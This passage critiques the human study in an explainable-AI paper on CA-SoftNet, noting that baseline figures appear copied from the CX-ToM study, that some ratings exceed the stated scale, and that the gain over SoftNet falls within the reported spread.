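They also ran a study with people, in which CA-SoftNet scored 76.2% for how well non-experts could anticipate its answers, against 29.2% for Grad-CAM. But the figures for Grad-CAM, CAM, SmoothGrad, TCAV and fault-lines, including the spreads, match those in *CX-ToM* to the decimal, so the researchers seem to have copied them from that experiment, which used a different classifier and different participants. Some average satisfaction ratings also exceed 7, although the stated scale runs from 1 to 5. The one close comparison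 is with SoftNet, an earlier concept-based model, which scored 75.6%. The difference of 0.6 points is smaller than the spread reported for either model.
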